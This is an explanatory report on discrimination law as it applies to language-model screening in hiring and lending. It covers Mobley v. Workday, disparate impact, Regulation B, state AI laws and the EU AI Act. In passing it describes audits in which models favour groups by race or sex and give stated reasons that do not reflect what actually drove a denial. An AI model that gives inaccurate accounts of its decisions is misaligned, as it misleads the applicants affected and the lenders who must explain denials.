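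Suppose a delivery company uses a language model to score applicants for dispatcher jobs from 0 to 100, and rejects everyone below 70. A Black applicant scores 67. His lawyers get access to the tool, submit the same résumé under several names associated with white people, and get an average of 72. They find a similar gap on hundreds of other résumés.

This is strong evidence that the model responds to race, but it may not prove intentional discrimination (disparate treatment). A model has no motives, and the company may not have known about the gap. According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the Supreme Court held in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) that intentional discrimination requires more than knowing that a practice affects one group more. The applicant could answer that *Hazen Paper* concerned a factor correlated with age, while here race itself changed the score. His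 case would be much stronger if the company had seen an audit showing the gap and kept using the tool, or had written a racial preference into the prompt.

Now suppose the same model deducts points for any gap in employment longer than six months. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, 400 men and 280 women reach 70. The impact ratio is 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold that US agencies have long used as a rule of thumb, and chance would almost never produce a difference that large. When the plaintiff's expert reruns the model without the deduction, 42% of men and 41% of women pass, which shows that the deduction causes the disparity. The company then has to prove that people with employment gaps make worse dispatchers. Even if it can, a rejected woman could win by showing that the company refuses to use a short dispatching exercise that predicts performance just as well and passes men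 and women at similar rates.

An expert can rarely isolate a single deduction in a language model's scoring and switch it off. The plaintiff also can't rely on the model's written reasons, which may not mention race or gender even when a decision depends on them. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 partly solves this problem by allowing a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis. The plaintiff could then challenge the score itself, and the company would have to justify it as a whole.

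The two claims also lead to different remedies. In cases about race, sex or religion, a plaintiff who proves disparate treatment can recover compensatory and punitive damages, usually up to a cap that depends on the employer's size. A plaintiff who proves only disparate impact can't recover those damages, but the court can award back pay and order the employer to change the practice.

### Which statutes cover hiring

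Three federal statutes cover most discrimination in hiring. Two apply to employers with at least 15 employees, and the other, which covers age, applies to those with at least 20.

| Statute | Protected characteristics | Can job applicants claim disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Race, colour, religion, sex and national origin | Yes |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 | Age, from 40 upwards | Courts disagree |
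| Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 | Disability | Yes |

The disagreement about age matters because the hiring audit by Bone and colleagues found a consistent penalty for older applicants. Federal appeals courts covering states such as Illinois and Florida have held that only existing employees, not job applicants, can claim disparate impact under the age statute. An applicant there would have to prove disparate treatment or use state law. Where applicants can claim disparate impact, employers have an easier defence than under Title VII, because they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

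### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells personnel software that many large companies use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time. Mobley and the other plaintiffs received some rejections within hours, which they take as a sign that no person had read the applications.

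Federal employment law mostly regulates employers and employment agencies, and Workday was not obviously either. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. According to the law firm Proskauer, he tried again with two more theories, including that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, supported him.

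On 12 July 2024, Lin accepted the agent theory. She again rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing in the complaint supported the claim that it recruited or solicited candidates, according to the law firm Seyfarth. She also rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case went ahead on disparate impact.

Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated a traditional hiring function, rejecting applicants, and that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" rather than just applying their criteria by rote. On this reasoning, a vendor whose software only filters out applicants without a required licence would have a better defence than one whose model decides who looks promising. A language model that scores whole résumés is closer to the second kind of tool, although the published rulings concern AI screening generally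 and don't depend on whether the tools use language models.

In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of people nationwide who were at least 40 and had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. They join the case only if they opt in. The standard for preliminary certification is low, and the main effect was that the court would have these people notified.

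Workday objected that it didn't recommend anyone. In response, Lin pointed to Workday's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a tool that compares an application with the job advert and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also argued that employers used the tools differently and that applicants had different qualifications. Lin replied that the central question, whether the system had a disparate impact on people over 40, was the same for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports that in July 2025 she refused to exclude applicants screened by HiredScore, which Workday had acquired after the lawsuit began.

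In January 2026, Workday argued that the age statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, citing the two appeals courts that agree, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. Lin, who isn't bound by those courts, ruled in March that applicants can bring such claims. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, since an appeal now wouldn't bring the case closer to an end. A higher court could still reverse the March ruling later, which would remove the federal age claim whatever the evidence shows.

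Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case under state law. Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, even for applicants who lived outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. She also held that California law makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs don't first have to show that Workday's customers are liable. For vendors based in California, the state-law ruling may matter as much as the federal agent theory.

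In the same ruling, Lin let a disability claim based on proxies proceed. One plaintiff alleges that hiring algorithms can screen people out based on signs of illness, such as medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery. This resembles the employment-gap deduction in the dispatcher jobs example. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable for screening its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

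On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify class actions. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, they allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' current workforces and so reproduces existing biases. Workday denies this. The plaintiffs also argue that Morehouse College, a historically Black college on Mobley's résumé, could have signalled his race. Such a cue helped candidates in the open models that Karvonen and Marks tested, so a plaintiff needs evidence about the tool the employer used.

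Workday responded on 10 November 2026 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. One opposes the class actions, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that:

- two different companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left each customer to switch them on;
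- there is no evidence that the tools scored most of the people who joined the collective;
- the plaintiffs' expert had no data on applicants' ages and declined to give an opinion on causation;
- applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

The missing age data could be the most serious problem for the plaintiffs, because a disparate impact claim has to start with a disparity. The comparison of employers is weaker evidence. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made just over 27 million offers, or fewer than 8 per 100 applications. Most applications fail whether or not an AI tool scores them, so rejections in both groups are little evidence of whether the tool lowered anyone's chances.

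Workday has its own tests for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see them. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Lin will hear both November motions on 9 March 2027. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

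The agent theory adds the vendor as a defendant but doesn't excuse the employer. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a lawyer's warning that the EEOC holds employers liable for their vendors' mistakes. An employer can't defend itself just by citing the vendor's claim that its screening tool is free of bias.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

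The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, but on 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement, and both did. The EEOC also deleted the guidance on AI hiring tools that it had cited in Mobley's favour, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

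The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The office argued that holding employers liable for unequal results, whatever they intended, pressures them to make decisions by race to even out the results.

The opinion also describes a much lighter burden of proof for employers, who would need to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. A plaintiff would have to prove that the practice directly caused the disparity and propose an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. In the dispatcher example, the company could probably defend its deduction by saying that recent experience is useful. Under the three-step test, the company has to prove that the deduction is necessary,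 and the plaintiff needs to propose an alternative only if the company succeeds.

Several former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises its main arguments. The officials note that Title VII has since 1964 banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that doesn't require a motive. They say the Justice Department identified no evidence that the guidelines push employers into decisions based on race, and that it relied on a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also call disparate impact one of the few legal safeguards that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers.

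The former officials have the better argument about what the statute requires, because Congress wrote the employer's burden of proof into it in 1991. The constitutional question is more open. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that lawyers see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*, and that the opinion focuses on race, where the court's majority is most sceptical of policies that consider group membership.

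In the meantime, individuals can still sue under Title VII, including for disparate impact. Federal agencies normally follow opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel, but those opinions don't bind courts, amend statutes or stop states from enforcing their own laws. A rejected applicant could still sue an employer that stopped checking its tools because the EEOC had lost interest.

The opinion also affects the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 rules on how employers should validate a test by gathering evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. Courts have long accepted this method as a way to prove business necessity. The EEOC's regulatory agenda set November 2026 as the date for a final rule rescinding the agency's interpretation of the guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC had not issued that rule when the law firm Ogletree Deakins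 reviewed the agenda in July, and such dates often slip. The agency's proposal to end the related record-keeping duties still had to go through public comment.

Other agencies also use the Uniform Guidelines, and the EEOC's agenda states that rescinding its own version wouldn't affect how those agencies apply them. But OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since issued an interim rule that removes the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. Selection methods for federal jobs must still be based on an analysis of the work.

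Rescinding the guidelines would remove an accepted way to defend a screening tool but leave the liability in place. Employers could find it harder to validate a language model, since they would have to persuade a court without an official method to follow. Courts may continue to use the same principles, because these rest on decades of research and earlier rulings. Ogletree Deakins therefore advises employers to keep their validation records.

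### Lending after the change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in any part of a credit transaction. It covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, as well as income from public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation B, which for decades recognised disparate impact. In 2026 the bureau changed the regulation in three ways, as Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes:

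- it removed liability for disparate impact;
- it narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit;
- it restricted special purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach groups that have had less access to credit.

On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League, a civil-rights organisation, and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the changes. This was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit statute against many non-bank lenders, had already stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August.

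This change weakens disparate impact claims more than the retreat in employment does. Title VII expressly allows these claims, so they survive the withdrawal of the EEOC's guidelines. The credit statute doesn't mention disparate impact. Lower courts have allowed such claims under it, partly because of Regulation B and the statute's legislative history, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute covers them. A borrower can still argue that it does, though the regulation now contradicts that reading.

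Disparate treatment remains illegal in lending, and some of the gaps found in the audits described earlier would probably count as disparate treatment. If a lender gave GPT-4 Turbo each applicant's race, as Bowen and colleagues did, and charged the rates it recommended, Black borrowers would have a strong claim. The neighbourhood audit by Agarwal and colleagues is a less obvious case, but its prompt included the percentage of minority residents, and the official commentary on Regulation B has long treated a denial based on the neighbours' race as discrimination. If a model were given only a postcode and penalised areas with low property values, the question would instead be one of disparate impact.

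The Fair Housing Act of 1968 still covers such cases for home loans. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the act allows disparate impact claims. The act applies to home lenders and to landlords who use a model to screen tenants. Federal agencies can change their own housing regulations, but only the Supreme Court or Congress can undo that decision. The court also held that a statistical disparity isn't enough on its own, and that the plaintiff must show which policy caused it. The act doesn't cover credit cards, car loans or student loans.

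State law can fill part of that gap. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, over its automated underwriting. The state alleged that the company had violated consumer-protection and fair-lending law. According to the state, Earnest's model for refinancing loans used the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at greater risk of denial or worse terms. The state also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and had failed to test its models for unfair results.

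A college's default rate is a proxy for race, like the university names that Cook and Kazinnik used to signal race to language models. The variable could have an unequal effect even if Earnest didn't know anyone's race. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and set up a system for overseeing them. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the model broke the law, and the case was not about a language model. But the settlement came three months after the executive order, and it shows that a state can pursue an automated lender while federal agencies withdraw.

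### When the output is only advice

Most of these laws regulate decisions about people, so they give little protection to someone who gets biased advice. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman to ask for a lower salary than it would suggest to a man, as several did in tests by Sorokovikova and colleagues. The developer isn't her employer, and the employer hasn't used the chatbot to evaluate her. If she asks for less and is paid less, she may have an unequal pay claim against the employer, but it would be hard to prove that the chatbot's advice was the cause.

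Liability is different when the model gives advice on behalf of the company making the offer. A recruiter that steers women away from technical vacancies could be liable as an employment agency, and a lender could violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if its chatbot discourages Black customers from applying. The lending case is harder to bring than it was before 2026 because Regulation B's wording is now narrower.

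### Models that favour women or minority applicants

Title VII protects everyone, including white people and men. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that plaintiffs from majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. The reversals found in recent hiring audits therefore create legal risk, just as the older gaps did. A man rejected by a model that favours women could use an audit of the model to argue disparate impact, or disparate treatment if he could also show a motive.

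A company may now face more risk from adding a statement on diversity to its screening prompt than from unintended harm to minority applicants, at least from federal enforcement. The government has abandoned disparate impact but still pursues disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, has encouraged white men to sue over diversity programmes that discriminate against them, and Bloomberg Government reports an increase in cases involving white men. The statement in the prompt could give such a plaintiff evidence of motive, even if it barely changes the model's output.

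The federal age discrimination statute doesn't protect younger people from an employer's preference for older ones, though some state laws do. The disability statute expressly bars claims by people who say they were discriminated against for not having a disability. A model that favoured applicants over 40 would therefore create much less risk of liability under federal law than one that favoured women, since men can sue for sex discrimination.

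The 1991 amendments to Title VII limit how an employer can correct a gap it finds. On employment tests, it may not adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the dispatcher example, this would rule out lowering the pass mark for women from 70 to 65 so that both groups pass at the same rate. Someone could argue that a model's rating of a résumé isn't a test, but a different pass mark for each sex would still look like disparate treatment.

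An employer can also be liable for throwing out test results because of race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment. An employer can justify discarding results only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and fear of a lawsuit isn't enough. The court accepted that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they use it.

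The legal risk of a correction therefore depends on its timing and form. Removing the employment-gap deduction for all applicants before the tool goes into use is much safer than adjusting women's scores afterwards. Training a model to shortlist a fixed share of women would be hard to defend because it resembles a quota. Editing the model's internal representations, as Karvonen and Marks did, is easier to defend because it aims to stop the model from using race and gender. But the method relies on group labels and can overcorrect, so a court might want proof of how it works in practice.

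The Supreme Court held in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) that employers can, in limited circumstances, prefer members of an under-represented group under a voluntary affirmative action plan. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on these plans on 30 June 2026, but the decisions still stand. They are unlikely to protect an employer whose model favours women or Black applicants by accident, because a lawful plan has to be deliberate, temporary and carefully limited. Lenders have a similar option in special purpose credit programmes, which the change to Regulation B has narrowed.

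## Which audits, notices and records are required of employers and lenders?

New York City requires employers to have some hiring tools audited for bias every year. Illinois, California and Colorado rely more on notices, records and human review. Lenders nationwide must explain why they denied credit. An employer or lender can break these rules even if its model treats every group alike.

### New York City's yearly audit

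New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. The law applies only if the tool's score or recommendation is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a person's conclusion. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent audit less than a year old and publish a summary of the results. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

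The auditor calculates an impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. Employers usually compare the result with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Kitahara and Yamaguchi propose using the same threshold to flag problems before an employer deploys a model.

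An impact ratio above 0.8 doesn't show that a model ignores race. Suppose a model accepts 50% of candidates with white-coded names and 47.9% of otherwise identical candidates with Black-coded names. The impact ratio is 47.9/50, or 0.96, well above 0.8. But in a paired audit of 24,000 pairs, that gap means 504 more acceptances for the white-coded names. If the model gave different answers in 1,400 pairs, 952 of them favoured the white-coded name and 448 the Black-coded one. McNemar's test statistic is then about 181, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the model almost certainly responds to the names.

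The rule can also raise a false alarm in a small sample. If a tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

Auditors under Local Law 144 normally use data on real applicants, whose qualifications differ. A low ratio may therefore reflect those differences, and a high ratio can hide a penalty against a group whose applicants are stronger. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, half of each group score above the median, and the employer interviews the 100 highest scorers, of whom 70 are men. The audit's ratio is 1, but women are 0.43 times as likely as men to get an interview.

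Few employers have published audits. In a study released in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit or notice breaks the law.

Enforcement has been weak too. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

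### State rules for employers

| Rule | Who is covered | In force from | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California employment regulations | Employers with at least five employees, and their agents | 1 October 2025 | Civil Rights Department and private lawsuits |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended by House Bill 3773 | Most employers with at least one employee in the state | 1 January 2026 | Department of Human Rights and private lawsuits |
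| California privacy regulations | Larger businesses and those that handle or sell a lot of personal data | 1 January 2027 | California Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Businesses and non-profits of any size | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general only |
| California SB 947 | Employers of any size | 1 July 2027 | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, intended or not, in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also prohibits them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Employers must give notice when they use AI for these decisions, but the law doesn't require an audit.

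California's employment regulations also apply existing discrimination law to automated decisions. Employers must keep the data from these decisions for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). J. J. Keller notes that the requirement was previously two years and that the four-year requirement also applies to employers' agents, such as hiring firms. Bias testing is voluntary, but in a discrimination case a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool, how good and recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results.

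California's privacy regulations apply to a narrower set of tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a tool is covered only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person has to:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to change the decision.

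A business that uses a covered tool must notify people beforehand, explain the tool's role on request and let them opt out. The opt-out has large exceptions, and Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* lists two that matter for hiring: the business can offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, or it can use the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided the tool doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on the second exception should have evidence that its tool meets that condition. The regulations also require documented risk assessments, according to Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*.

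The test for human involvement could exempt many tools without reducing their influence. In the screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues described earlier, participants could choose any candidate, yet they largely followed a biased AI. An employer whose recruiters do the same might still argue that the recruiters reviewed the output, so the employer should record how often they disagree with the tool.

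### What happened to SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a California bill on automated workplace decisions, in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). He signed its successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026.

The new law's main duties concern discipline and dismissal, so they don't help rejected job applicants. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer can't rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person has to corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel files or the employee's work. If that person can't corroborate the output, the employer can't use it.

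The employee must receive a separate written notice with the decision, and can ask for a description of the personal data the system used. The law also bans using such a system to infer an employee's protected status. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Once the state shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline someone, the employer must prove that it complied or didn't primarily rely on the system.

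### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The act imposed a duty of reasonable care and required yearly impact assessments. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the replacement drops both but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when a tool's output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This includes many tools that fall outside California's privacy regulations because a person makes the final decision. The company using the tool has four main duties:

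1. Before using the tool, it has to give a clear notice, which can be a prominent public one.
2. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it has to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain how to request more information.
3. On request, it has to explain how to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained person who can override the decision and doesn't simply defer to the tool.
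4. It has to keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years after the decision.

An adverse outcome can include a higher price or worse terms if these are likely to limit someone's access to a service. This could matter in lending because several of the models Bowen and colleagues tested approved Black and white applicants at similar rates but recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants.

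The law excludes product recommendations and tools that only summarise information for a person to review. The exclusion for summaries leaves a gap, because a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification can affect the decision. General chatbots are exempt if nobody intends or configures them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use, so an employer that sets up a chatbot to rank résumés would probably be covered.

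Developers must tell the companies using their tools about intended uses, known limitations and the kinds of training data. If a tool leads to unlawful discrimination, courts will divide fault between the developer and the company using it according to their roles. Neither can generally shift liability for its own conduct to the other by contract. Complying with the notice rules is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

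The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. Individuals can't sue under the new law, though they keep their rights under existing discrimination law.

The state published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The state had kept the January date and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that this promise isn't binding. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

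### Has the federal government overridden these laws?

The federal government has put pressure on states over their AI laws. GLACIS (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, lists an executive order of 11 December 2025, a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and a White House proposal from March 2026. Only Congress or a court can override these laws, and the guide reported in June 2026 that neither had done so.

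Colorado also faced a lawsuit from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the old act while the case continued, according to LawFuel. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the challenge could delay the new law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for Colorado's law and California's privacy regulations, so companies should prepare for that date.

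### Reasons for denying credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to know why a lender turned them down. Under Regulation B, the lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it denies credit, it has to give the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or got a low score on its own system. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

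The 2026 changes to Regulation B weakened protection against disparate impact but left this duty in place. Federal agencies enforce it, and applicants can each sue for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit report to identify the agency that supplied it.

As in hiring, the reason a language model gives may have nothing to do with its decision. Suppose a model denies a mortgage and cites the applicant's debts, which take up 48% of her income. The lender reruns the application with debts at 30% of income, and the model still denies it. The lender then restores the original debts and changes only the neighbourhood's minority percentage, and the model approves the loan. A notice citing her debts would be misleading, and the effect of the minority percentage would be evidence of discrimination.

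Rerunning an application with one factor changed can help a lender identify the reasons for a denial, but it doesn't work in every case. If high debts and a small deposit are each enough for a denial, correcting only one won't change the decision, even though both matter. The lender would have to test combinations of factors and repeat the runs to allow for random variation.

The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that lenders shouldn't simply copy a model's reasons into a notice. A model can give too many reasons, as well as the vague and unfounded ones described earlier. Qwen2.5 7B gave an average of 4.5 to 6 per denial, depending on the group and state, while the commentary on Regulation B says that more than four are unlikely to help an applicant.

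Agarwal and colleagues note that Regulation B was written to cover reasons that lenders compose themselves. They ask whether a model's reason should have to be traceable to facts in the application, and who is accountable when the model belongs to another company. Part of this is already settled, because the regulation requires lenders to give accurate reasons whatever software they use. A safer design is to make the decision with a scoring model whose factors the lender can measure, and use a language model only to put those factors into plain English.

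### Rules from the buyers of mortgages

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae buy home loans from lenders, so they can impose rules by contract. Both now require lenders that sell them loans or service those loans to document and oversee their use of AI. Freddie Mac's rules, issued in December 2025, took effect on 3 March 2026. Fannie Mae issued its own in April 2026. A lender that breaks its contract may have to buy back loans or may lose its right to sell new ones.

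These rules matter partly because many lenders don't build their own tools. Agarwal and colleagues cite figures that 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024 and that 63% of those relied on other companies' products. They note that the two frameworks focus mainly on monitoring outcomes. A lender could therefore find equal approval rates and still miss unequal or invented reasons for denial.

### Are applicant scores consumer reports?

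*Kistler v. Eightfold* could give job applicants rights similar to those people have over their credit reports. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they match a vacancy. They allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants from outside sources and that its reports to employers are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provide.

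If the applicants are right, employers would need an applicant's written permission before obtaining a score. Before rejecting someone because of the score, an employer would have to give them a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. Eightfold would have to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy, show applicants their files and investigate errors they report. Wilful violations carry damages of $100 to $1,000 per person, so a vendor that scores millions of people could owe a large sum.

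The main question is whether the vendor assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others, or only provides software that employers run on their own files. The applicants' argument is stronger against a product that adds outside data than against a language model that reads only the submitted résumé. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that supported the applicants' view of such scores, but withdrew it in May 2025. Courts can still interpret the statute themselves.

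The claim doesn't require proof that the scores are biased, but it could help people who suspect discrimination by letting them see their score and the information behind it. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, have had to fight for data in court.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruiting people and assessing their creditworthiness as high-risk uses of AI. The recruitment category includes filtering applications, evaluating candidates and targeting job adverts. The credit category excludes fraud detection. The act can also apply to companies outside the EU if the AI system's output is used in the EU.

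Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. As Kitahara and Yamaguchi explain, these include managing risks, checking data, being transparent and allowing for human oversight. The provider must examine its data for likely biases, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, and assess whether the system complies before putting it on the market.

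A deployer, such as an employer or bank that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and appoint competent people to oversee it. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. Lenders must assess a credit-scoring system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Someone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

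An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to screen applicants takes on a provider's duties, even if it didn't build the model, because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller businesses.

These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. EU data-protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

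### Records that serve several regimes

California's employment regulations and Colorado's law require employers to keep hiring records for four years, while Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months. A company covered by several rules must keep each record for the longest period that applies to it.

| Record | Rules it helps to satisfy |
|---|---|
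| Model version, prompt, settings and dates of changes | Colorado, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, EU AI Act |
| Each applicant's inputs, the model's output and the final decision | California employment regulations, Colorado, Regulation B, EU AI Act |
| Selection rates and scores by group, with the test method and any changes made in response | New York City, California employment regulations, EU AI Act |
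| Main factors behind each adverse decision, with evidence that they affected it | Regulation B, Colorado, EU AI Act |
| Name and training of the reviewer, evidence considered and any change to the result | California privacy regulations, SB 947, Colorado, EU AI Act |
| Copies of notices and the dates sent | New York City, Illinois, California, Colorado, Regulation B |
| Vendor's instructions, known limitations and test results | Colorado, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, EU AI Act |
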